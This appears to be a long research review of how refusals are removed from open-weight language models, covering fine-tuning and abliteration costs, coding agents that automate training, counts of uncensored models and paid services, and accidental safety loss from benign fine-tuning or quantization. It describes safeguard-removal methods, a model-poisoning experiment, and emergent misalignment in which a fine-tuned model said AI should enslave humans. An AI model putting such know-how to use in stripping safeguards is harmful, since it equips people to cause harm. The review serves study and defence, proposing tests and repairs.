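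The most independent figure comes from the Financial Times, although the newspaper worked with Alice on testing the altered models. It reports removing the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes "without any specialist hardware", in an article carried by The Irish Times. The article doesn't specify the machine or the size of the model. Llama 3.3 was released with 70 billion weights, and according to Lermen and colleagues, a model of that size needs at least 35 GB of memory, even at four bits per weight. That would fit on an expensive desktop computer but not on a $400 laptop.

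The evidence for the $400 laptop figure is thin. WYSU reports it as a remark by Schwartz, with no test to support it. The figure may well be right for small models, but the price may have risen for the strongest ones. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, six times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2 70B, the most capable open model when Meta released it. The two sums may not cover the same work, and GLM-5.3 can do far more than Llama 2 70B.

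Secretly compromising an open model is a different kind of alteration from removing refusals, but it costs a similar amount. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a security researcher who did it in about an hour for under $100.

### Methods, hardware and menus

Better methods explain most of the fall up to 2024. Volkov measures it in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and gives hundreds for 2022, tens for 2023 and minutes for 2024. Cheaper rental doesn't change how many hours a job takes. Faster processors and differences between the models may account for some of the fall, but one this steep must owe a lot to adapters, compression and more efficient training code. Abliteration then removed the need for training. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it takes less computing than fine-tuning, and they found that it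 did less damage to a model's ordinary answers.

Improvements in small models have mattered more than cheaper hardware. The free Google service that Volkov used runs on the T4, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2018, so suitable hardware existed years before the methods did. Volkov points out that models with 65 billion, 8 billion and 3.8 billion weights, released within about 15 months of one another, had similar scores on a standard knowledge test. A person with a modest computer can now alter a much better model than would once have fit on it.

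The largest models still require specialised hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit handles models of up to about 300 billion weights, but only on a server with eight H100s, a type of data-centre processor that few individuals own. People can rent H100s for $2.50 to $3 an hour each, according to *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), so eight would cost $20 to $24 an hour. That is affordable for a short job, but renting and setting up a server takes skill.

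Graphical interfaces account for hardly any of the fall in the time and money needed to remove refusals. LlamaFactory had a web interface in July 2023, three months before Lermen and colleagues published their paper, and none of the later savings depended on it. Volkov used the programmers' version of Unsloth's software, about 20 months before the company launched Studio. The program behind the 2026 headlines is run by typing commands.

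An interface could still affect who tries to remove refusals, since many people who are comfortable with menus have never typed a command. An experiment in web development suggests how much this can matter. *NoCodeGPT* (2023) describes an inexperienced person who tried to build a web application with plain ChatGPT and completed none of the tasks. The researchers then built a no-code layer on top of the model, and in the larger of two tests, seven of 11 beginners completed every task. However, the comparison is weak because only one person used plain ChatGPT, and ChatGPT in 2023 left users to run the code themselves.

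### Coding agents

AI coding agents have since taken over that part too. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. In December 2025, Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* introduced an add-on that lets Anthropic's Claude fine-tune open models. The user describes the job in ordinary language, and the agent picks a processor to rent, chooses between an adapter and full training, submits the job and stores the finished model. According to Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page, the agent can also estimate the cost and convert the model to run on the user's own computer. Both descriptions come from companies promoting the product, but independent tests show that agents can do this sort of work.

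Rank and colleagues gave agents a small base model, one H100 processor, internet access, ten hours and a target, with no training data or starter code. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model with 4 billion weights to write short programs. Its first attempt at training ran out of time, so it cut the amount of data and started again, then tracked down a missing file that had stopped the tests from running. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0 to 37.3%. The agent's fees came to $4.62, and the processor would have cost up to about $30.

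The best agent averaged 23.2% across all the tasks, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers had trained. Agents did much better on narrow tasks. One trained a Google model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, while Google's own version did so 67% of the time. Removing refusals is probably closer to a narrow task than to training a good general assistant, because success is fairly easy to define and measure. But none of the tasks involved refusals, and a commercial agent might decline to remove them.

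Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, reviewed 1,338 runs of the same test. They call the agents reliable, though by their own count only 900 of the runs started training. The agents fixed bugs and adjusted settings well, but changed strategy in only 2.1% of the steps from one training attempt to the next. A single instruction from a person to try something else raised scores by up to 17 points. Expertise therefore still helps when the first approach fails. But the obvious approach to removing refusals has worked on most models since 2023, so the agents' weakness may offer little protection.

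An agent also did better when Lim and colleagues gave it a library of fine-tuning advice, a journal and a second agent to assess its work. With these, it closed 75% of the gap to the developer's version, up from 49%. Hugging Face's add-on supplies a broadly similar library.

Agents may also prepare the training data, which no-code tools mostly leave to the user. *TREX* (2026) tests agents on 10 realistic fine-tuning jobs, some of which come without any training data, so the agent has to build its own. The agent can also be an open-weight model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that an open-weight model of around 30 billion weights, trained to run fine-tuning projects, became competitive with the far larger GLM-5.2. When an open model runs on a private computer, nobody can monitor or block what its user asks for.

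All this makes a graphical interface less important than it seemed in 2023. Users still need to know what the options in a menu mean, whereas they can ask an agent for help.

### Who can do it now

Each group below is much larger than the one before it, so the argument about misuse depends heavily on which of them can remove refusals.

Machine-learning specialists could do everything in the table by 2023. Later developments saved them time and a little money.

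Programmers with no background in machine learning were the next group able to remove refusals. Free fine-tuning software gave them worked examples to copy in 2023, OpenAI's hosted service let them fine-tune without their own hardware, and by 2024 the computing cost almost nothing. They still had the nuisance of finding training data until abliteration programs made it unnecessary.

Schwartz and Ethayarajh are worried about computer users who can't program. From 2023, graphical tools let these users train a model but didn't help them find examples that would remove refusals. With Weidmann's program, released in 2025, they no longer have to find examples and only need to type two lines. A coding agent that agreed to help could type those lines for them. The best evidence that someone in this group has succeeded is the Financial Times test, which the law firm Akerman attributes to a journalist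 at the paper. However, a journalist investigating the subject with help from an AI security company isn't typical of the group.

There is no recorded case of people who only use chat websites altering a model. They don't need to, because others offer altered models and websites that run them. In *The AI Threat We're Not Talking About* (2026), Samuel Hunter (NCITE) and Hughes write that removing safeguards is now "an advertised service".

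### The study that would settle it

No published study seems to have observed beginners trying to remove a model's refusals, and the closest studies involve other tasks. *IntentTuner* (2024) recruited six people who had never fine-tuned a model and six experts to train image generators for ordinary purposes. In *InFiConD* (2024), all ten participants improved a small vision model without writing code, each making a handful of adjustments. *generAItor* (2024) gave non-experts a text-generation tool with a fine-tuning function, but the researchers left that function out of the study for lack of time.

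Researchers could run a proper test quite safely by training a small model to refuse questions about a harmless subject, such as gardening, and asking participants to remove the refusals. They would recruit programmers, computer users who can't program and people who only use chat websites, and give everyone the same computer, a day and a small budget. Within each group, they would randomly assign participants to use a program with typed commands, a graphical version of the same program, a general no-code training tool or a coding agent. The first two would use the same method, so any difference in their results would be due to the interface.

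The researchers would then ask each model new gardening questions and check that it still worked normally otherwise. They would also ask participants whether they thought they had succeeded, since someone who can't tell a working model from a broken one hasn't mastered the job. If any participants gave up, the researchers would record the stage they had reached. Specialists would have to confirm beforehand that the gardening refusals were about as hard to remove as real ones.

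If non-programmers did equally well with typed commands and with menus, the removal method itself would be what makes the work accessible to them, and restricting graphical tools would achieve little. If most of them succeeded only with menus, the interface would matter a great deal. If most of them failed with both, the reports of removal in minutes would mainly describe what people with computer skills can do.

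## Whether people alter models themselves or download altered ones

Most people who use an altered model probably didn't make it. Thousands of ready-made ones are free to download, and several companies now sell online access to them. That weakens the case against no-code tools, because a person who can't remove a model's refusals can use a copy that someone else has altered. The evidence has a large gap, though, because researchers have counted files, websites and forum posts but hardly ever users.

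### How many altered models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unaltered model, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

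A keyword can't show whether a model has lost its refusals, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests, with five unaltered models for comparison. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Partial answers counted as compliance, and some requests were unsafe only by Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. A more important limitation is that 18 of the 20 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, whereas the search had also collected role-play models that may refuse as often as they did before they were altered. The test is good evidence that models with those labels have mostly lost their refusals, but the result may not hold for all 8,608 models.

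Two other studies counted differently. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for any model without working safeguards, including models that never had any. They started from known examples and used software to find others that descended from these or shared their training data. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, separated original altered models from compressed copies of them.

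| Source | Date | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without working safeguards, copies included | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching the keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
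| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or made with Weidmann's program | Over 6,500 |

Only the two figures from the NPR report that WYSU carried are roughly comparable, and they show a tenfold rise in about two years. The rise started from a low base, since abliteration was new in 2024. The July 2026 figure is based on a wider set of tags than the May one, so the difference between them isn't growth. Uploaders also choose their own tags, and can add "uncensored" to attract attention or leave it off to avoid notice.

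### Who supplies them

In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and 20 received 85.8%. (The abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of providers, but the body of the paper shows that it refers to five accounts.) It looks as if a handful of skilled people are altering models for everyone else.

10a Labs found a different division of labour, in which altering models is fairly widespread but a few accounts make most of the compressed copies for home computers. At least 1,055 accounts had published original altered models, and 61% of those had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had posted compressed copies, but three were responsible for 52% of the copies. The largest of the three, which also tops Sokhansanj's list, takes requests from the public and has automated much of the work. Only 24% of the people making originals also posted compressed copies.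 They can leave that step to others, as one producer did whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people.

Of the repositories Sokhansanj studied, 53.5% contained files in a format designed for running models on ordinary computers. But quantized (compressed) models got only 10.1% of the downloads, so Sokhansanj concluded that users preferred full-size models they could alter further. The 10.1% figure is probably too low. The study counted any model without a clear label as uncompressed, and the largest account, which distributes compressed copies according to 10a Labs, had 21.5% of all downloads by itself.

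Easier tools have clearly increased the number of people who make altered models. In October 2025 nobody had published one made with Weidmann's program. In November people published 132, more than half of that month's originals. Producers had published about 89 originals a month by all methods over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About half of the program's users published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

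It is less clear whether this extra supply reached more users. 10a Labs also counted new GitHub applications that used altered models. These rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise sped up in mid-2025, before Weidmann's program appeared. The company links the timing to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to install and run models at home and appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications. Open models were improving over the same period, so the timing alone can't prove that Ollama caused the rise. Still, if a shortage of people able to alter models had been holding developers back, the applications should have multiplied after Weidmann's program came out, not before.

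### Why downloads don't count users

Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of people who download a model. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time, while a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face's download counts also leave out people who get the file from another website, and Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other hosts.

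People can also fake download counts. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that had recorded more than 200,000 downloads in a day. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls the figure "likely artificially inflated".

Some headline figures are for unaltered models. The cybercrime study's abstract mentions an uncensored model with over 19 million installs. This is Mistral 7B as the French company Mistral released it, a base model that nobody had trained to refuse. Seven of the ten most-downloaded models in the study are their developers' own releases, and they account for about 40% of all the downloads it recorded. Including them makes sense in a study of what criminals can use, but nobody needed a tool to remove their refusals, and their popularity doesn't measure demand for altered copies.

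Download counts exclude people who alter a model but don't publish it. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Weidmann's program had 17,800 stars on GitHub, which are a kind of bookmark, and 1,781 forks, which are personal copies of its code. Only about a thousand accounts had published a model altered by any method. Many people who star a program never run it, but private alteration could easily be more common than the number of published models suggests.

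### What people build with them

Developers of websites and apps mostly seem to use models that others have already altered. Lin and colleagues began with 188 websites that advertised uncensored AI text services. They identified the models behind 65 of them by checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, and 52 used at least one open model without working safeguards. By far the most common service, on 37 of the 52 sites, was role-play that the researchers classed as "not safe for work", a label covering erotic, dark and self-harm themes. Ten sites offered help with hacking or malicious code. A few companies had trained their own models, but 18 sites used the most popular published one.

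Customers of these sites don't have to alter or download anything. One erotic role-play service had over 14,000 active users, according to figures on its own discussion server. The study's introduction says many of them pay a monthly subscription, but the researchers could identify only 183 accounts that said they had paid, a figure they present as a minimum.

Underground forums provide more direct evidence about criminals. Lin and colleagues searched three of them and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most advertised applications. In the rest, experienced users taught others to build their own, and one listing gave instructions for assembling a malicious chatbot from models already on Hugging Face. This supports the idea that would-be criminals download models. However, the researchers found the listings by searching for the names of published models. That method would miss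 people discussing how to alter a model themselves, like the forum user Alice found recommending Weidmann's program.

On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used an altered model, recommended one or chose one by default. The company classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues had earlier examined 229 such applications and judged that only 14 (about 6%) were built for malicious services. Eleven of the 14 were for role-play and three for storytelling, all classed as "not safe for work".

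The two studies used different criteria for what to count, which may explain much of the gap. Two security professionals reviewed the smaller set by hand, whereas 10a Labs relied on a single pass by an AI classifier and didn't measure its accuracy, so the 25% is best read as a rough estimate. The applications averaged about seven stars each, and most seem to have attracted little interest.

10a Labs gives the example of a GitHub user who published two tools, one for hacking and one for generating malware, both running on the same ready-made altered model. The malicious part of such tools is in the instructions and the surrounding software, so the developer doesn't need to alter the model any further.

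### Paying for access

In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Sokhansanj described cloud access to uncensored models as rare, but companies have since made cloud access to them much easier to get.

Venice.ai sells access to both uncensored models and ordinary ones from the big developers. It commissioned a well-known producer of altered models to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and volunteers reposted the result 73 times on Hugging Face. It also sells access to a Chinese model altered with Weidmann's program. Its basic uncensored model costs 20 cents per million tokens of input, or several long books' worth of text.

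The start-up Abliteration released a large model on 31 August 2026 and a cheaper one in October. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) that the company built the large model on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had released in August. The company says the altered model kept its reasoning and programming abilities, and markets it for security work and agent testing that other models refuse. The service won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it can't produce images or video.

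So a company that advertises a model without refusals still refuses some requests, and it can enforce those refusals because the model runs on computers it controls. A user who downloads an altered model faces no such limits.

The critics are more worried about who else will buy access. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, warned of a "nightmare scenario" and a grey market supplying companies with jailbroken models. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. Their concern applies most to very large models like GLM-5.3, which few people could run at home even if they had an altered copy. AllModels, a reseller, now offers that model from several providers through its *Abliterated Model Router*, so customers who lose one supplier can move to another.

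### The risk to people who download

Anyone who downloads an altered model has to trust whoever uploaded it. The malicious repository that HiddenLayer found imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It included a program that installed software to steal personal information if the user ran it on a Windows computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers then found six more repositories with similar code, one labelled "uncensored".

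One case in six doesn't show that altered models are more likely than others to carry malware, but the people who want them have less protection. Someone who wants an ordinary Google model can get it from Google, but an altered version has no official source. Scanning for malware also wouldn't reveal whether the uploader had secretly changed the model's behaviour.

Users who alter the official release on their own computers avoid most of these risks, provided that the tool is safe. For cautious users, including criminals, this may be a better reason to do the work themselves than any shortage of altered models to download.

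### What is left for no-code tools

Ordinary users have little reason to alter new models themselves, because someone else usually does it soon after release. Weidmann altered Gemma 4 almost at once, and Abliteration was selling an altered GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release. Only one person has to alter a model for others to use it, and the first to do so tends to be a specialist who doesn't need a no-code tool.

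Private variants are different because they aren't published for others to download. A company might want to remove refusals from a model it has already trained on its own records. Someone else might not want a record of downloading an altered model. No-code tools would suit both, and the models they altered would not appear in any of the counts.

Specialised uses are probably the most important. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 models in their study were advertised for "not safe for work" role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Removing refusals alone doesn't make a model good at either, so developers often train it further. Someone can also download an altered model and fine-tune it, as the maker of one model in the study did. They then don't need the hard-to-find examples used to remove refusals by fine-tuning, only ordinary training, which no-code tools do well. A plentiful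 supply of altered models may therefore make training tools more useful to someone who wants a model specialised for a harmful task.

The same study comes closest to measuring the share of models made with no-code tools. It found 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning. The descriptions of 451 models, about 4% of all the models in the study, named training tools such as Unsloth and LlamaFactory. But the 451 also include models made with programmers' libraries, and the descriptions don't show whether people used menus or typed commands. The data also ends in July 2025, eight months before Unsloth launched Studio.

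Better records could settle much of this question. 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for 21% of original models, and for another 17% it knew only that the maker had used abliteration. Toolmakers could have their programs label each exported model with the program's name and whether the user worked through menus. Some people would delete the label, but most hobbyists probably wouldn't bother. Hugging Face could publish how many different accounts and IP addresses download altered models each month, without identifying anyone.

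Neither step would show how people who do harm get their models. Police and security companies are better placed to find out. When they recover an altered model from a suspect's computer, they could compare its weights with those of published copies. An exact match would be strong evidence that the suspect downloaded it. Without a match, they could look for training files and check which software produced them. They would also need to ask whether a published model would have served the suspect just as well, since a home-made model adds little to the harm if an equally good one could have been downloaded.

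## Safeguards lost by accident

Anyone who fine-tunes a model can accidentally remove its refusals, even by training it on harmless examples, but people who use no-code tools are probably less likely to know this or to test for it.

How much the loss of refusals matters depends on who uses the model. It makes little difference if the model only sorts one person's invoices. It matters much more in a chatbot that a school opens to its pupils, who may ask it for anything.

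### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Fine-tuning looks for a change to the weights, $\Delta$, that makes the answers in the training set as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta + \Delta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the original weights, $u_i$ for the request in example $i$, and $a_i$ for the desired answer. The sum covers only the $m$ new examples, so if none of them is a harmful request, training does not penalize a change that ruins the model's response to harmful requests. Ordinary instruction data also consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers. Training on it makes the model more likely to begin any reply by helping.

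In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each layer of a Llama model favoured refusing harmful requests or complying with them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose in the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. When they replaced the final layer's activity with its activity from before the fine-tuning, the model regained 96.9% of its original preference for refusing.

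*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) offers another explanation for the loss, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old learning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several more, including similarity between the new examples and those used in safety training. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that, at least after brief training, the model hasn't forgotten how to refuse, but something else is overriding that ability. That would explain why refusals are fairly easy to restore.

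### What the measurements show

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues, who removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, also trained that model and Llama 2 7B with one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies. The share with the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on Dolly, another public dataset, weakened the safeguards slightly less. Deliberate training on 100 harmful examples weakened them much more, raising the shares to 91.8% and 80.0%.

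Guo and colleagues repeated the Alpaca test on newer models and compared full training with adapters. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully:

| Harmless training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| All the weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| Adapter, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| Adapter, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |

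The dramatic figures are for full training, but a no-code user with a gaming card would train an adapter, and a small adapter did no harm here. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. After an adapter was trained on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.00 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.01 before. With 1,000 examples, three models' scores stayed close to their starting levels.

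Training with adapters doesn't always preserve refusals, though. For *SafeTune* (2026), Seth, Sadhu and colleagues trained adapters on four models with up to five kinds of harmless data, and 15 of the 16 resulting models refused less than their originals. Mathematics data lowered the average refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while the Dolly instruction dataset lowered it by 26 to 44. Code data barely affected one model but cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. These results are from single runs by a company that publishes a repair tool, but independent work also found that refusals fell. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rates dropped to between 60% and 67% after adapter training on medical questions or general instructions.

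The amount of training probably explains some of the disagreement between these studies, and the choice of test explains more. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of requests on one benchmark and 22.1% on another, so a researcher who ran only the first would have found little wrong.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) included harmless training in *TamperBench*, a benchmark mainly of deliberate attacks. They trained models on 1,350 passages from a collection of books, tried 40 combinations of settings, and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost little ability. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. Nobody fine-tuning in good faith would search for the most harmful settings, so 0.35 is closer to the worst accidental result than to a typical one.

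Results for published models are also mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Most of the controlled tests used models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show how the largest recent models would respond to fine-tuning.

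### When bad examples spread

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it misbehave broadly, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In 2025 they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

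The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant secretly harming the person it was supposed to help, and the model learned that character along with the code.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarises later findings on when this happens. Incorrect advice in other subjects can cause it, and it also occurs in models that never had safety training. It tends to be stronger in larger models and often appears suddenly during training. Researchers traced it to a "toxic persona" feature in a model's internal activity. Strengthening the feature produced the bad behaviour, and weakening the feature suppressed that behaviour.

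A no-code user could cause this by training a model on posts from a forum full of bad medical advice. The best-known experiments used data that was bad throughout, so it is less clear how much bad material in an otherwise decent dataset would have the same effect. Counting refusals might not reveal the problem, because Betley and colleagues found that their model behaved differently from one trained to accept harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that measures different kinds of emergent misalignment separately.

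### Whether compression weakens refusals

Many no-code users also quantize their models, or download models that someone else has quantized. Quantization changes every weight slightly, so it could affect refusals without any training. At eight bits per weight, it seems to be safe. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and found that 8-bit quantization did not significantly change how often they complied with harmful requests. Up to 10% of replies changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse, but these changes roughly cancelled out. A user who compared only a handful of replies could easily conclude that quantization had made the model more or less safe overall.

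Rounding the weights to four bits affected the three models differently. When Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant reply, Qwen 2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the cause was the particular way the software rounded the weights. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for home computers, did not change the behavior of either Qwen 2.5 3B or Llama 3.2 3B.

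Larger changes have appeared at lower precision. Kaya cites an audit in which some compressed models, including 2-bit and 3-bit ones, differed from their originals by up to 57 points in refusal rate, while no Q4_K_M model differed by more than three points. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work in which moderate 4-bit compression preserved or even improved a model's trustworthiness. So for most home users, quantizing to four bits or more is a smaller worry than fine-tuning. But Kaya tested developers' own models, and a no-code user may compress one whose safeguards fine-tuning has already weakened.

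Some programs also have a separate setting that compresses the KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found no precision that was safe for every model. Refusals collapsed at six bits in one Qwen model, but only at two bits in Llama and Gemma. The Qwen model also became much worse at following ordinary instructions, so its user would probably have noticed a problem.

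### What a user would notice

Users may get no warning that fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards. The progress chart in a training program usually shows how well the model fits the new examples, so it can look perfect even as the model stops refusing harmful requests. Testing the model in a chat window reveals the loss only if the user thinks to type in such requests.

Testing a model's abilities does little to reveal lost safeguards. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples using an adapter. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 65.3%, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its medical exam score held steady, but its refusal rate on one safety benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

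A standard safety test can miss harms specific to the task a model is fine-tuned for. Seth and colleagues also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. It got better at the task, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending, the share of replies that justified a decision by traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Fine-tuning had worsened a fault the original model already had.

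SafeTune and TamperBench can both measure how much fine-tuning has reduced a model's refusals, but they run from code or a command line, which no-code users are trying to avoid. A graphical tool could run a short safety test when training ends and show the result next to the chart.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to train conservatively, with an adapter and no more data than the task needs. Qi and colleagues found that training settings more aggressive than those recommended generally increased the damage to safeguards.

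They also tried mixing in safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and suggested that open-source training programs should do this by default. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply 5.5% of the time, and fine-tuning on Alpaca raised this to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca reduced the rate to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, so mixing reversed less than half of the increase.

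Guo and colleagues got far better results by adding safety examples after the main training. Ten examples reduced harmful answers to zero in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This may be partly because no later training followed that could undo the repair. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The ability tests were multiple-choice, so they didn't measure whether the repaired models had also started refusing harmless requests.

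Other repairs edit the weights directly. Seth and colleagues worked with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had lost refusals through training on code. They added to it the difference in weights between a version with extra safety training and the original. This took seconds and raised the average refusal rate from 51.1% to 71.1%, still below the original 80.3%. Repeating the fine-tuning with a protective method took hours and reached 95.0%. Such a high rate could mean that the model now refuses too much, and the researchers warn that their average doesn't distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones. Another repair reduced a model's mathematics score to zero, while the protective training in RefusalGuard slightly lowered performance on the fine-tuning task.

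Whichever remedy people choose, they need to test the model with the same harmful requests before and after training. A few hundred requests would be much more reliable than a dozen, because so many individual replies changed in Kaya's 8-bit copies. Some should relate to the model's intended use, since general requests revealed so little about the loan model. The test should also include harmless requests that sound alarming, to check whether the repair has made the model refuse too much.

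## What a text model enables once it stops refusing

Removing a model's refusals adds nothing to its knowledge or skills, so how dangerous the altered model is depends mainly on how capable the original was.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measure what they call the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The direct way to measure it would be to ask realistic questions about weapons and attacks, then compare the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk in itself. So they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

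$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers to nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to fulfil. The researchers had an AI model write 1,111 such requests, and another AI judged the replies.

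Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score becomes 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.63. The new score is 19 times the old one, although the model's accuracy on the knowledge questions is still 70%.

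Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while altered ones complied with up to 95%. Most originals therefore scored below 0.05 at every size, while the scores of altered models rose with size. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied far more often than the other originals. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

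A developer who tests only the finished model, with its safeguards on, would miss this growth. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

No-code tools on home computers can handle only fairly small models, which are the ones with the smaller safety gaps.

### What multiple-choice questions miss

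It is hard to tell from the scores how dangerous a model is. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. If it complied with 95% of dangerous requests, it would score 0.24, which looks alarming. Guessing also hides some of the growth in knowledge with model size. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 55% accuracy means that it knows about 40% of the answers, and 85% means about 80%. By that reckoning, the largest Llama model knew about twice as many of the answers as the smallest.

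Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that their measure may be too high if this is wrong. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that the datasets are deliberately small and may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities.

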